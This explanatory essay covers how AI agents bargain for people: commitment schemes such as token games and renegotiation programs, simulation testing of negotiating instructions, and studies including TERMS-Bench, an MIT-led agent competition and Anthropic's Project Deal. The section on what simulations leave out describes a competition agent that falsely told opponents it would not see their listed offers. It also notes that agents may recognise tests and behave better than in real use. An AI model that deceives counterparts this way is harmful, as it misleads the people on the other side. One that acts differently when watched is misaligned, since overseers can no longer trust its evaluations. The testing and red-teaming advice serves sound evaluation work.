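A clash of tokens must still be bad for the delegates, or both would always dare. A driver who would have won 5 must still get 5, which leaves at most 3 of the 8 for the loser. The gap between winning and losing, which was 4, therefore has to stay at least 2, so the token game can shrink differences by half at most. Swerving against a daring opponent was 10 better than crashing and must still be at least 5 better, so the mildest clash possible in this game is 3 − 5 = −2.

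### Burning money, paying each other and selling a bet

Token games often can't help without side payments. If a default outcome can't be made better for one player without making it worse for another, its payoffs must stay the same. When a player's payoffs differ between two such outcomes, the rule mv + b must leave both unchanged. This requires m = 1 and b = 0, which leaves every payoff unchanged. In ordinary Chicken, (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5) are outcomes of this kind, so no token game helps.

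Burning money means committing to destroy some of one's own payoff. In the game where Player 1 has a trusting action that Player 2 can exploit, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token game moves all of Player 1's payoffs halfway toward 6 and leaves Player 2's unchanged. A default outcome that gives Player 1 4 and Player 2 0 must therefore become 5 and 0. The principals can produce this by having Player 1 trust and Player 2 not exploit that trust, which gives each player 5, and then having Player 2 burn its 5. If Player 2 kept the money, its delegate would have a new reason to aim for that outcome. In two-player games where plain token games offer no improvement, burning money can help only one of the players.

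Token games can achieve much more with side payments. In Chicken with Concede, a token game without them could help only Player 2. Side payments can also work when no player has a dominated action. Suppose that in ordinary Chicken, Player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for daring while Player 2 swerves. If the tokens show that only Player 2 would have dared, the principals have Player 1 dare and Player 2 swerve, and Player 1 pays Player 2 4 units. The payoffs are then 2 and 5 instead of 1 and 5. However, Player 2 never gains from this arrangement, whatever the outcome.

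In the symmetric version, every outcome except the crash adds up to 6, so payments alone can't help. The principals can instead sell a security, a contract that pays its holder depending on the tokens. If both tokens are "dare", the drivers swerve, which gives them 3 each, and each pays the holder 12. They end up with −9 each, the same as in a crash, and the holder gets 24. After any other tokens, the holder gets nothing, and the drivers swerve and pay each other whatever restores the default payoffs.

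If each delegate dares with probability 1/6, both dare one time in 36, and the security is worth 24/36 = 2/3. If an outside bettor pays that much for it, each driver gets 1/3 up front, and the drivers' combined average rises from 5.33 to 6, the most they can get in this game. This works like insurance in reverse, since the drivers collect a fixed sum first and pay out after a bad result. Only the bettor needs to forecast how the delegates will behave.

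Selling the security must not change how the delegates play. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the principals make no other commitments before the sale, because a promise to bargain harshly would raise the price. The bettor must be unable to influence the delegates, and the price must stay hidden until the delegates have chosen. Keeping the money in escrow is one way to hide it. If no bettor will name a price, two pairs of principals with separate disputes can swap their securities.

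The packaging firm and the mill could use this for their pulp. They would trade at 80 even if their agents failed to agree, but each would then pay its gain of 20 to the holder of the security, for a total of 40. A bettor who put the chance of failure at 25 percent would pay 10 for the security, or 5 to each company. If the companies were privately sure of a deal, the security would be worthless, and a bettor who suspected this would offer very little. Any price above 0 would still leave both companies better off, before legal fees.

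### A test on 350,000 random games

To see how often each method is useful, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions. They drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1, so the two players' payoffs add up to 1 on average. They then searched each game for the improvement that most increased the players' combined payoff, treating all outcomes that survived the elimination of dominated actions as equally likely.

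| Method | Improvement exists | Average gain | Only one side can gain | Sides want different improvements | Kept at the other's favorite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed agreement | 7.5% | 0.044 | 0% | 2.7% | 14% |
| Fixed agreement with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 | 0% | 5.4% | 10% |
| Plain token game | 9.0% | 0.046 | 1.0% | 3.2% | 15% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 | 2.6% | 3.2% | 14% |
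| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 | 33.0% | 8.4% | 9% |
| Changed goals | 6.4% | 0.042 | 0% | 0.2% | 46% |
| Changed goals, copied actions | 7.4% | 0.048 | 0% | 0.7% | 75% |
| Changed goals with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 | 0% | 7.4% | 7% |

The average gain counts games without an improvement as 0. The last column covers only games where the two sides want different improvements, and shows how much of its best possible gain a player keeps if the other side's preferred improvement is chosen. "Changed goals" is the method the two parliaments used, and "copied actions" lets the principals duplicate an action so that the delegates' goals can treat the copies differently.

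Token games with payments work far more often than the other methods, but in 71 percent of their successes only one side can gain. The other side loses nothing by signing, but has no reason to sign. The side that gains could pay the other to sign, but would then end up worse off if the delegates reached an outcome that the token game doesn't improve. Token games with payments let both sides gain in about 13 percent of games, only slightly more than changed goals with payments do.

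Payments also make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the selection problem. With payments, each side can ask for nearly the whole gain. Under the Nash bargaining solution, a standard compromise that maximizes the product of the two gains, a player keeps 62 percent of its best possible gain in token games with payments, compared with 82 percent with changed goals and 92 percent if the principals can also copy actions. Real disputes may be harder to settle, because the calculation assumes that both sides know what every improvement is worth to the other.

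Success rates rise if delegates also avoid any action that is worse than some random mixture of others. Token games with payments then work in 52 percent of games, and those with burning work in 16 percent, up from 11. The games tested were random tables of numbers, unlike real negotiations, so these figures are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often a firm will find an improvement. The test did not include the scheme that uses outside bettors, which in theory works for almost any game in which the players can lose by failing to coordinate.

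### Checking a promise after the event

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld use token games because outsiders can check afterwards whether the principals kept their promises. Their example is a dispute over a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each country can claim the disputed part or the whole seaway, either by using its navy or by announcing the claim. Claiming the whole seaway backfires if the other country claims only part, so by default both claim the disputed part.

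If only one country sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements instead, each gets 2. If both send their navies, they go to war and each gets −10. If both countries expect 5, they would need an agreement worth 10 in total, but no outcome is worth more than 7.

The token game turns each payoff v into 0.6v + 2, so 5 and 0 become 5 and 2. To produce that result, the countries draw lots that give the first the whole seaway with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. The country that gets everything receives 8 and the other −1. Two announcements become 3.2 each. (The paper's table puts a clash at −5.5, but the formula gives −4, which the countries can produce with an even chance of war or joint control.)

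Enforcing this doesn't require inspecting a commission's motives. The countries can seal their tokens in envelopes, or use a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a choice without revealing it. Similar methods produce a coin toss that neither side can rig. Everyone can then see whether each country did what the tokens and the lots required, and a country that didn't can be punished by a court, under a contract or through damage to its reputation. Since the method requires no assumptions about how the players reach their decisions, the principals can even play the token game themselves.

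However, a country may be very tempted to break the agreement. One that would have won 5 by default now has a one in three chance of ending up with −1, so it is safe only on average. The penalty for a breach has to outweigh what the country would gain by sending its navy after losing the draw. Token games without lotteries avoid this problem, but they allow fewer outcomes.

Another weakness of promises to fight or burn money is that both principals would prefer to cancel them after a clash. In Chicken with Concede, the agreement sometimes requires both drivers to crash on purpose. They could get the same payoffs by swerving and burning 5 each, ideally from deposits held by a third party. Even then, the principals might ask for the money back, and delegates who expected that would dare more often. A bettor with a claim to the money has good reason to insist on payment, so the security may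 be easier to enforce than a promise to burn money.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider promises to avoid certain actions, and promises to act as a player would have done by default. A player making the second kind of promise has to prove what its default was, for example by having publicly arranged to follow the advice in a forthcoming paper. If every player can prove its default, an improvement exists whenever at least one possible default outcome can be improved on. A neutral server could run two AI agents on the original negotiation, record the result and carry out a better one. The record would be useless if the agents guessed that their clash would have no consequences.

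### Renegotiating instead of clashing

An arrangement that would make everyone better off can still fail if one principal refuses it, and DiGiovanni gives three reasons why one might. The other side may take part and demand more because it is now protected. It may stay out and bargain harder against anyone known to take part. Or both sides may be willing in principle but insist on different improvements.

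DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé examine these incentives in program games, where each side submits a program that can read the other's. Unlike in Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments, the players have probabilities for what the other side will submit, though these may be wrong. In their example, two people use AI assistants to schedule a meeting. The first person gets a payoff of 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second gets the reverse. Slot 3 gives each person 1. If the assistants name different slots, the two people don't meet and both get 0. If each person thinks the other's assistant will probably give in, each has their own assistant insist on their favorite slot, and they don't meet.

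A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program as its default. When it is paired with another renegotiation program, it computes the outcome the two defaults would produce. If that outcome is bad and both programs specify the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. Here, both could replace any mismatch with slot 3.

Adding renegotiation to a program can't hurt its owner as long as other programs don't punish it. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or names a different improvement, the result is what the defaults would have produced. If the two programs name the same improvement, the result is at least as good for both. DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that each player is certain there will be no punishment and that an indifferent player chooses to renegotiate, but they allow the players almost any other beliefs about each other.

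The selection problem remains, because the first person might name slot 1 as the improvement and the second slot 2, and they would still disagree. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore let each program list every improvement it would accept, and the list can depend on the other program. A rule then picks an outcome that is on both lists. The players have to use the same rule, but they have little reason to disagree about which one, because they can adjust their lists to get the same results under another rule.

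Each player adds a fallback to its list. The fallback gives the other player no more than that player's lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, unless that player would have received more anyway. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. A player who holds out and ends up with the fallback therefore does no better than by giving in completely. If both players add such fallbacks, each is guaranteed at least its own lowest efficient payoff. In the scheduling example, this is 1 for each person, so the meeting takes place. In ordinary Chicken it is also 1, whereas a crash gives −9.

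The guarantee adds nothing in the pulp purchase. Any price from 60 to 100 is efficient, so the worst efficient payoff for both the firm and the mill is 0, the same as without a deal. The fallback protects principals from results worse than surrender, such as a war, and most failed purchases are not that bad. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that in some cases players with reasonable beliefs will not improve on the guaranteed minimum, so it can't be raised in general.

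The fallback also requires a stronger belief. Each player must be certain that adding it will not make the other program remove anything from its list or add anything except similar fallback outcomes. DiGiovanni concedes that the published algorithm undermines this certainty, because it offers the fallback to any program of the right type, including one that has become more aggressive, so a player risks little by choosing an aggressive program. Offering the fallback only to programs that don't bargain harder in response looks like a simple fix, but DiGiovanni has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

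The published result also assumes that the players commit at the same time. In practice, one side might announce its program first to influence the other. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds in that case, but DiGiovanni wants to check it more carefully. Players may also react to crude signals, such as whether the other side renegotiates at all, rather than to the details of its program. A program that treats every renegotiator as an easy target would contradict the belief that nobody punishes renegotiation.

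### When protection raises demands

A fallback can make players more aggressive, much as insurance can make people careless. Suppose both drivers in ordinary Chicken know that a clash will give them 1 each instead of −9. Daring now yields 5 against a driver who swerves and 1 against one who dares, while swerving yields 3 and 1. Daring is never worse, so both drivers may well dare and get 1. Without the fallback, they would have averaged 2.67 each in the equilibrium where each dares one time in six. The fallback improves the result of every clash, but it can cause so many clashes that both drivers end up worse off.

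Token games are less exposed to this danger. In Chicken with Concede, each principal's real payoff is 0.5v + 2.5, so a principal ranks a bold delegate and a mild one exactly as before. The two parliaments lack this safeguard, so they have more reason to appoint bold commissions.

DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that a principal could require of the other side before taking part. Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had not taken part. Foreknowledge independence means that the agent makes the same demands it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart would not take part.

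An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. DiGiovanni's example is an agent that demands 60 percent of a resource whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded only 50 percent had it known the other side would not take part. It chose the higher figure because it expected protection. Likewise, a driver who dares against everyone because most opponents offer a fallback meets the first condition, but will crash when an opponent who offers no fallback also dares.

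The case for participation independence is that a principal facing an agent that satisfies it gets no tougher demands by taking part than by refusing. When both sides commit simultaneously, this condition and the assumptions about beliefs are enough to make each side willing to take part. Some researchers consider foreknowledge independence important, though DiGiovanni is less sure of the exact argument for it. Its clearest benefit is that being prepared to renegotiate doesn't make an agent more dangerous to those who never adopt renegotiation.

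The second condition may also affect whether a developer gives an agent its surrogate goal before or after the agent's demands are set. An agent that already has the surrogate goal when it sets its demands has a reason to keep them moderate, because it has something to lose if someone threatens that goal. If the demands are set first, whoever sets them can expect later threats to target a goal they don't care about, so they have less reason to be moderate.

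Checking either condition requires knowing what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose. Programs in a program game can read this from each other's code, but a firm can't read it from a language model. DiGiovanni plans to study whether principals could replace this check by giving an agent a surrogate goal and leaving all the bargaining to it, since the other side would then only need to verify the goal.

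A firm could support participation independence more simply by leaving its agent's instructions with a third party before learning whether the mill will take part, and letting the mill read them afterwards. The mill could then see that the firm had not raised its demands after learning that the mill had agreed. It still couldn't tell whether the firm had asked for more from the start because it expected the mill to agree.

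## Testing an instruction against many simulated negotiations

A firm can simulate hundreds of negotiations, with different opponents and prices, to find out where an instruction fails before spending real money. It can watch what the language model does in each one, which it couldn't learn by looking inside the model. It doesn't need to forecast which opponent it will face.

Planners already test water systems and insurance laws this way, using a method called robust decision-making. Lempert and Popper developed it at RAND, a US research organization, out of work done there in the early 1990s. They look for actions that will do "a reasonable job" compared with the alternatives, no matter what happens.

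*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a four-step cycle for finding the futures in which a plan fails, instead of choosing the best plan for a single forecast. The people affected by a decision first list their goals, their options and the things they can't predict. Analysts then use computer models to run each option through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. Next, they search the results for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes. Finally, everyone weighs what they would have to give up to remove those failures, and either settles on a plan or revises it and starts again.

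### A water plan and an insurance law

In 2005 a water agency in Southern California planned to meet growing demand by using 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water. The plan did not account for climate change, so RAND tested it under 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, the economy and the agency's ability to carry it out. The plan failed in nearly 120 of them, by the agency's standard that a total cost, including the cost of shortages, at least 20 percent above its original estimate was a failure.

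Lempert and colleagues traced the failures to three conditions occurring together: rainfall dropped by at least 10 percent, the amount soaking into the ground dropped by at least 3 percent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Without that combination, the plan generally worked.

RAND then kept the plan's first steps but added a rule for adjusting it. Every five years the agency would compare projected supply with demand and act if the gap exceeded a set threshold. This rule reduced failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with more recycling and more storage for dry years, which failed in 25 cases. Adding every improvement on the list would have removed almost all failures, but that plan was the hardest to carry out.

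Under maximin, the agency would have ranked the plans only by their worst case. Two plans with the same worst case would have tied, even if one failed in 25 cases and the other in 120. The agency instead accepted some failures in return for a plan it could manage.

However, 25 failures in 200 cases do not mean a 12.5 percent chance of failure, because the count would have been higher if the analysts had included more dry futures. Choosing the plan with the fewest failures therefore has the same weakness as assigning equal probabilities, since the answer depends on how someone divided up the possibilities. The list of conditions that cause failure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how many tested cases meet them.

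The method can also cover people whose behavior nobody can predict. In 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, two government agencies estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. They assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied that payment from 0 to 100 percent of the losses, along with 16 other factors. The guarantee saved taxpayers money under most of the assumptions, and the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion at almost any payment above zero.

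### 180,000 negotiations between AI agents

A firm testing a negotiator needs simulated opponents. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) created hundreds of them by holding a competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, all of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Participants practiced on the sale of a used lamp, and a preliminary round then tested 254 agents on the price of a table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, a job contract and a rental contract. Each agent faced every other agent in both roles, and the two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations.

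Another model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests). The table uses estimates by Vaccaro and colleagues that include both sides' traits, and shows how an agent's result changed, on average, with a 50-point increase in each score. Across all negotiations, including those without a deal, agents gained on average $28 on the chair and 1,900 points on the rental contract.

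| 50 points more of | Chair, all negotiations | Chair, deals only | Rental, all negotiations | Rental, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own warmth | +$3 | no clear effect | +228 points | −88 points |
| Own dominance | +$3 | +$4 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Opponent's warmth | +$4.50 | +$1.50 | +325 points | +84 points |
| Opponent's dominance | −$2.50 | −$4 | no clear effect | −23 points |

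Warm agents did better on the rental contract because they reached more deals, even though they got slightly worse terms. An agent earned 500 points if the negotiation broke down and about 2,700 on average if it succeeded, so reaching a deal mattered far more than getting better terms. A firm with a second supplier ready to sell at nearly the same price has less to gain from warmth. One of the competition's organizers adds, in Walsh's MIT article *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other is cold.

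The opponent's warmth made more difference than the agent's own, so an instruction can look good merely because its test opponents were friendly. The traits of both sides together explained only about 1 percent of the variation in what agents gained on the chair. These traits can help a firm compare instructions over many negotiations, but they are nearly useless for forecasting a single night's results.

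Participants' intuitions were a poor guide. After seeing their results from the preliminary round, they made their agents less warm and more dominant on average, although warmth was associated with better results in both rounds.

### Mapping personalities

The people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better instructions in other ways, so the competition can't show how much warmth itself helped. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose giving otherwise identical agents target levels of warmth and dominance, such as 50 and 80, and checking the agents' messages to see whether they behaved accordingly. Researchers would then vary both traits in small steps and map the results.

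Researchers would also vary the opponent's personality. With five levels of each trait, there are 25 personalities and 625 pairings of agent and opponent. Results for each pairing could show, for example, that a friendly manner works with a friendly seller but fails with a pushy one, which an average over all opponents would hide. They could also have an agent start warm and become firmer toward the end, at a point they choose in advance.

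Vaccaro and Curhan have proposed this method but have not yet reported a map of how settings affect behavior. They warn that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not change behavior as much as raising it from 70 to 80, and that different models may express the same setting differently. A small firm could start by testing two or three clearly different negotiating styles and leave smaller differences to researchers.

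### What a high rate of deals conceals

Models newer than GPT-4o-mini rarely fail to reach a deal when one is possible. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 12 newer models closed 95 to 99.9 percent of the possible deals, compared with 52 percent for GPT-4o-mini. If warmth helps mainly by keeping negotiations from breaking down, it may help these models less.

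Zhang and colleagues built TERMS-Bench, a test in which the opponent is a program with a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency and a bargaining stance. Fixed rules with some randomness determine its offers, and a language model only puts them into words. The researchers therefore know how much each agent could have gained, which they wouldn't know if a language model made the opponent's decisions.

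An agent's score is the share of the available gain that it wins. In the pulp negotiation, the firm would pay up to £100,000 and the mill would accept £60,000, so the available gain is £40,000. An agent that pays £80,000 for the firm wins half of it. A missed deal scores 0.

| Agent | Possible deals closed | Share of the gain won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.61 |
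| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.52 |
| Fixed rule, conceding 30% each time | 99.9% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.19 |

The fixed rule moves 30 percent of the remaining distance to its reservation price with every offer. It closes as many deals as the best language model by giving away most of the gain. If these shares carried over to the pulp negotiation, Claude Opus 4.6 would win about £28,000 of the £40,000 and Doubao about £21,000. But a manager who looked only at the number of deals would slightly prefer Doubao.

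TERMS-Bench has six kinds of opponent, which differ in how strongly they react to the agent's last moves, how much their messages reveal about their stance, and how erratic or aggressive they are. All 13 language models won less when the opponent's messages contained useful clues. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to agents conceding too much to friendly opponents and reacting badly to pressure. The loss shrank for all 11 models they retested with real products and price histories from Amazon. A firm can therefore try giving its agent a market price as a reference, or showing it the other side's offers without the messages.

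Each model kept much the same bargaining style against all six opponents, and the differences between models were larger than those between opponents. The instructions stayed the same here while the model varied, the reverse of the MIT-led competition. A firm should test the exact combination of model and instruction that it plans to use.

Small losses can also accumulate. When Zhang and colleagues had seven models trade repeatedly with limited cash and running costs, five survived every session, but GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half of its sessions.

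### A test plan for buying pulp

The packaging firm could run a modest version of this in a few days. It sets 95 as the most its agent may pay and compares four instructions:

- The limit alone.
- The limit and a friendly manner, with plenty of questions.
- The limit and a tough manner, with a low first offer and slow concessions.
- The limit and a fixed schedule of offers, with the agent writing only the messages.

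The firm then needs simulated opponents for its agent. A spreadsheet can set the mill's offers, as the program does in TERMS-Bench, while a language model writes the messages. The firm might include a candid mill, a silent one, one that mirrors the agent's concessions, an erratic one, one that invents deadlines and rival buyers, and one that tries to trick the agent into revealing its limit. It should test each with a lowest acceptable price of 60, 75, 90 and 105, where the right result at 105 is no deal.

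That makes 24 situations. With 20 runs in each, every instruction is tested in 480 negotiations. In the competition, the rankings of the leading agents stabilized after about 200 negotiations each, so 480 should be enough to compare instructions overall, though not to measure rare failures in a single situation.

The firm should define failure before it sees any results. It might count a run as a failure if the agent pays more than 95, reveals that limit, misses a deal with a mill that would have accepted 75, or closes a deal but wins less than a quarter of the available gain. The firm could reject any instruction under which the agent exceeds the limit even once, or fails in more than 3 of the 20 runs in any situation.

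Suppose the tough instruction fails in 48 of its 480 runs, and 36 of those failures come from the 40 runs in which a mill with a lowest price of 60 or 75 invents a rival buyer. The average failure rate is 10 percent, but the rate in those 40 runs is 90 percent. The firm can tell the agent to keep to its planned offers whenever the mill's agent mentions a rival, then run all the tests again. It should also keep a few opponents back for a final check, because otherwise it may end up with an instruction that works only against the opponents used to revise it.

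A model that handles a situation correctly once may fail the next time, so the firm runs each situation 20 times. If an agent succeeds in 97 percent of runs overall and its failures all occur in the same few situations, the firm can rely on it in the others. But if every run has an independent 3 percent chance of failing, the agent will succeed in all 20 runs in only about 54 percent of situations. The firm can also divide the 20 runs among four wordings of the situation to see whether success depends on the phrasing.

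A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems. An agent with a 14 percent chance of failing in some situation would pass all of 20 independent runs about one time in 20. An agent with a 0.6 percent chance of failing would pass all of 480 runs about as often. If one failure could ruin the firm, even 480 clean runs are not enough evidence to rely on the instruction alone.

### When to withdraw the agent

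As with the water agency's five-year check, the firm can review its purchases in blocks of ten and withdraw the agent if two or more in a block fail. The firm won't know the mill's true lowest price, so it has to judge failure by something it can see, such as a price well above what other mills quoted that week. If the agent fails 3 percent of the time, the firm will withdraw it needlessly in about 3 percent of blocks. If the failure rate rises to 30 percent, the firm will withdraw it within one block about 85 percent of the time.

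The firm should stop the agent at once if, for example, the agent tries to pay more than 95, the vendor changes the model, or the other side uses a tactic that wasn't in the tests. The firm also needs to decide beforehand who will take over the purchase, since withdrawing the agent halfway through a negotiation could leave the factory without pulp.

### What simulations leave out

The firm can only simulate opponents that somebody has thought of. One agent in the MIT-led competition asked its opponents to list their next offers, including their "best and final offer", and falsely told them that it wouldn't see the answers. In one negotiation over the chair, the buyer listed $100, $110 and $120, and the seller accepted $120. This agent came second in value claimed. Testing the buyer only against friendly and tough sellers would not have revealed this trick. The firm could find some of these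 tricks, but not all of them, by inviting outsiders to attack the agent and offering a small prize to whoever gets it to accept the worst deal.

The agent may also recognize a test and behave better than it would in a real negotiation, as Järviniemi and colleagues suspected of newer models in their cybersecurity exercises. The firm can make its simulations harder to recognize by using real product names, past emails and the same software the agent will use for purchases. It can then start with small real orders and compare the agent's behavior with the simulations. If the agent concedes much faster to the real mill, the simulated results are of little use, though a match on small orders doesn't guarantee the same behavior on a large one.

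The test results may no longer hold after either side updates its agent. A newer version can be a worse negotiator. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 won 0.61 of the available gain, up from 0.53 for GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.7 won 0.66, down from 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6. The firm should save its simulated mills and run all 480 negotiations again before it lets an updated agent buy anything. The mill can update its own agent without telling anyone, so the firm should also repeat the tests periodically with new opponents, even if nothing has changed on its own side.

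## What instructions changed when AI agents bargained for real people

In December 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude trade employees' own belongings, including a folding bike, a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. Unlike deals with a simulated mill, these deals affected real people. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes what the Claude agents did and what the employees thought of the results.

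Claude interviewed 69 volunteers from Anthropic's San Francisco office for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Anthropic used the answers to write separate instructions for each person's agent and gave everyone a budget of $100. For a week, the agents posted items, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system. They couldn't consult their owners, who had to accept every deal. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

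Four copies of the market ran in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants learned which market counted only after a final survey. It was one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then met and swapped the goods.

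### The cost of a weaker agent

Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, so it could compare how the same person did with each. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about an eighth of the $20 average price. In one case, Haiku offered a lab-grown ruby for $40 and settled for $35, while Opus asked $60 and several agents bid the price up to $65. Anthropic notes that these estimates could be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

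The owners mostly did not notice the difference between the two models. They rated the fairness of the Opus deals at 4.05 on average and the Haiku deals at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. They also ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which model had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result.

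With only 28 people, the test could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus. People also had reasons besides price to rank a bundle highly, since someone may prefer a bundle with a better book to one that cost $5 less. Still, a firm whose agent regularly pays an eighth too much can't count on its staff to notice from reading the deals.

### Asking for a hard bargain

Some participants wanted a friendly agent because they would be trading with colleagues. Others wanted a tough one, including a buyer who told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

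Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively sold their items for about $6 more. But these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and once Anthropic accounted for that, the difference shrank to about $1 and could have been due to chance. They also weren't significantly more likely to sell, and buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't pay less.

The last column of the table gives a rough 95 percent range for each effect, calculated from Anthropic's p-values.

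| Difference | Effect on price | Rough range |
|---|---|---|
| Seller has Opus, not Haiku | +$2.68 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Buyer has Opus, not Haiku | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |
| Seller wants aggression, same asking price | +$0.95 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
| Buyer wants aggression | +$0.56 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |

Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions. The ranges are too wide to support that for buyers, because an aggressive instruction could have saved them $3 and the experiment might not have detected it. Participants also chose their own bargaining style, whereas Anthropic assigned their models at random. This weakens the comparison, because people who ask for a tough agent may differ in other ways, such as what they own.

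The agents did follow instructions about style. One participant asked his agent to act like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent role-played tipping its hat and wiping away a tear, and negotiated the price of the folding bike down from $75 to $65.

### When people write the whole prompt

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra reached nearly the opposite conclusion about instructions. They asked people to write a "strategic playbook" for an AI agent that would negotiate over a used 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. If they failed to agree, both sides got nothing.

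Each participant wrote one prompt for a buyer agent and one for a seller agent, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked before submitting them. Their bonus was the average of what their two agents won, divided by 1,000, so winning half the money in both roles earned $2. Other participants negotiated over the same car in person, in real time.

Everyone had the same goal and the same facts, so if the prompts had made no difference, the results would have varied only because of the language model's randomness. Bronevetsky (2026), in *Agentic Interactions*, a summary of Imas's talk of the same title, reports that who wrote the prompt accounted for 73 percent of the variation. Imas and colleagues could explain 63 percent from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the text of the prompts, but only 16.9 percent from the writers' measured traits. These shares overlap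 because the agents knew nothing about the writers, so a trait could affect the result only through the prompt.

eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* gives more detail. The company sells simulations of buyers and has a commercial interest in showing that prompts matter, so its account needs some caution. It reports that 299 people wrote prompts and 304 negotiated in person. Results varied 16.5 percent more between agents than between people. About 35 percent of the deals people made in person split the money equally, compared with about 14 percent of the agents' deals.

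Skill at bargaining may not carry over to writing prompts. According to eLLMo, women did worse than men when selling the car in person, but the selling agents they instructed did better than men's. A firm therefore can't assume that its best buyer will write its best prompt. Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the separate skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goal.

### Why the two studies disagree

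Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its result and this one, but the studies measured different things. Anthropic tested whether one feature of the instructions, aggressiveness, changed the average price, while Imas and colleagues measured how much of the variation came from all the differences between authors' prompts.

Prompts can make a large difference even when tough and polite agents do equally well on average. Suppose half the people who ask for a tough agent also explain when it should give ground, and their agents win $3,000 of the $4,000 at stake. The other half's agents refuse every compromise and win nothing. Tough agents then average $1,500, and if every polite agent wins $1,500, the two groups have the same average. In the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, warmth and dominance also explained very little of what agents gained when bargaining over a chair.

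The participants also had different amounts of freedom in writing their instructions. Anthropic wrote the final instructions itself from short interviews, which probably removed much of the variation in people's wording. The car traders wrote their entire prompts themselves and revised them after seeing how they worked. But Bronevetsky reports that the organizers gave fixed minimum and maximum prices as an example of a bad prompt, so the experiment shows little about how much results would vary if everyone had used strict price limits.

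The goals also differed. The car traders had a small bonus and one aim, to win as much of the $4,000 as possible. Anthropic's employees were trading real possessions with people they would see the next day, and some cared more about seeming nice than about a few dollars. They also owned different things, so a high price could reflect the quality of the instructions or of the item. To isolate the effect of the model, Anthropic compared each person's results across markets, which removed any effect of that person's instructions that was the same in every market.

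The studies also disagree about how much a better model helps. Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference to the car negotiations. Anthropic's agents had to search hundreds of listings and compete with other bidders, which may have given a stronger model more ways to help than it would have when bargaining with one opponent over a known sum. Anthropic also compared its best model with its smallest, so a firm choosing between two strong models might see a much smaller gap.

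Some instructions change more than tone. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the level of patience written into each side's prompt explained 90 percent of the variation that the experimenters' settings produced in how the gains were divided. The high asking prices in Project Deal may have worked similarly, since they gave the agents a different starting point. A firm that wants a better price should probably work on figures and on when to concede before it worries about sounding tough.

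Even a good prompt may achieve little against some opponents. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) covers 1,049 games in which one agent asked another for money that the second had orders to keep. Which agent held the money explained about half the variation in the amount transferred, and which agent asked for it explained about 2 percent. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22 and 4 percent. Rewriting the appeal made no meaningful difference. The order to keep the money may explain part of the holder's effect, because some models follow such orders more strictly than others.

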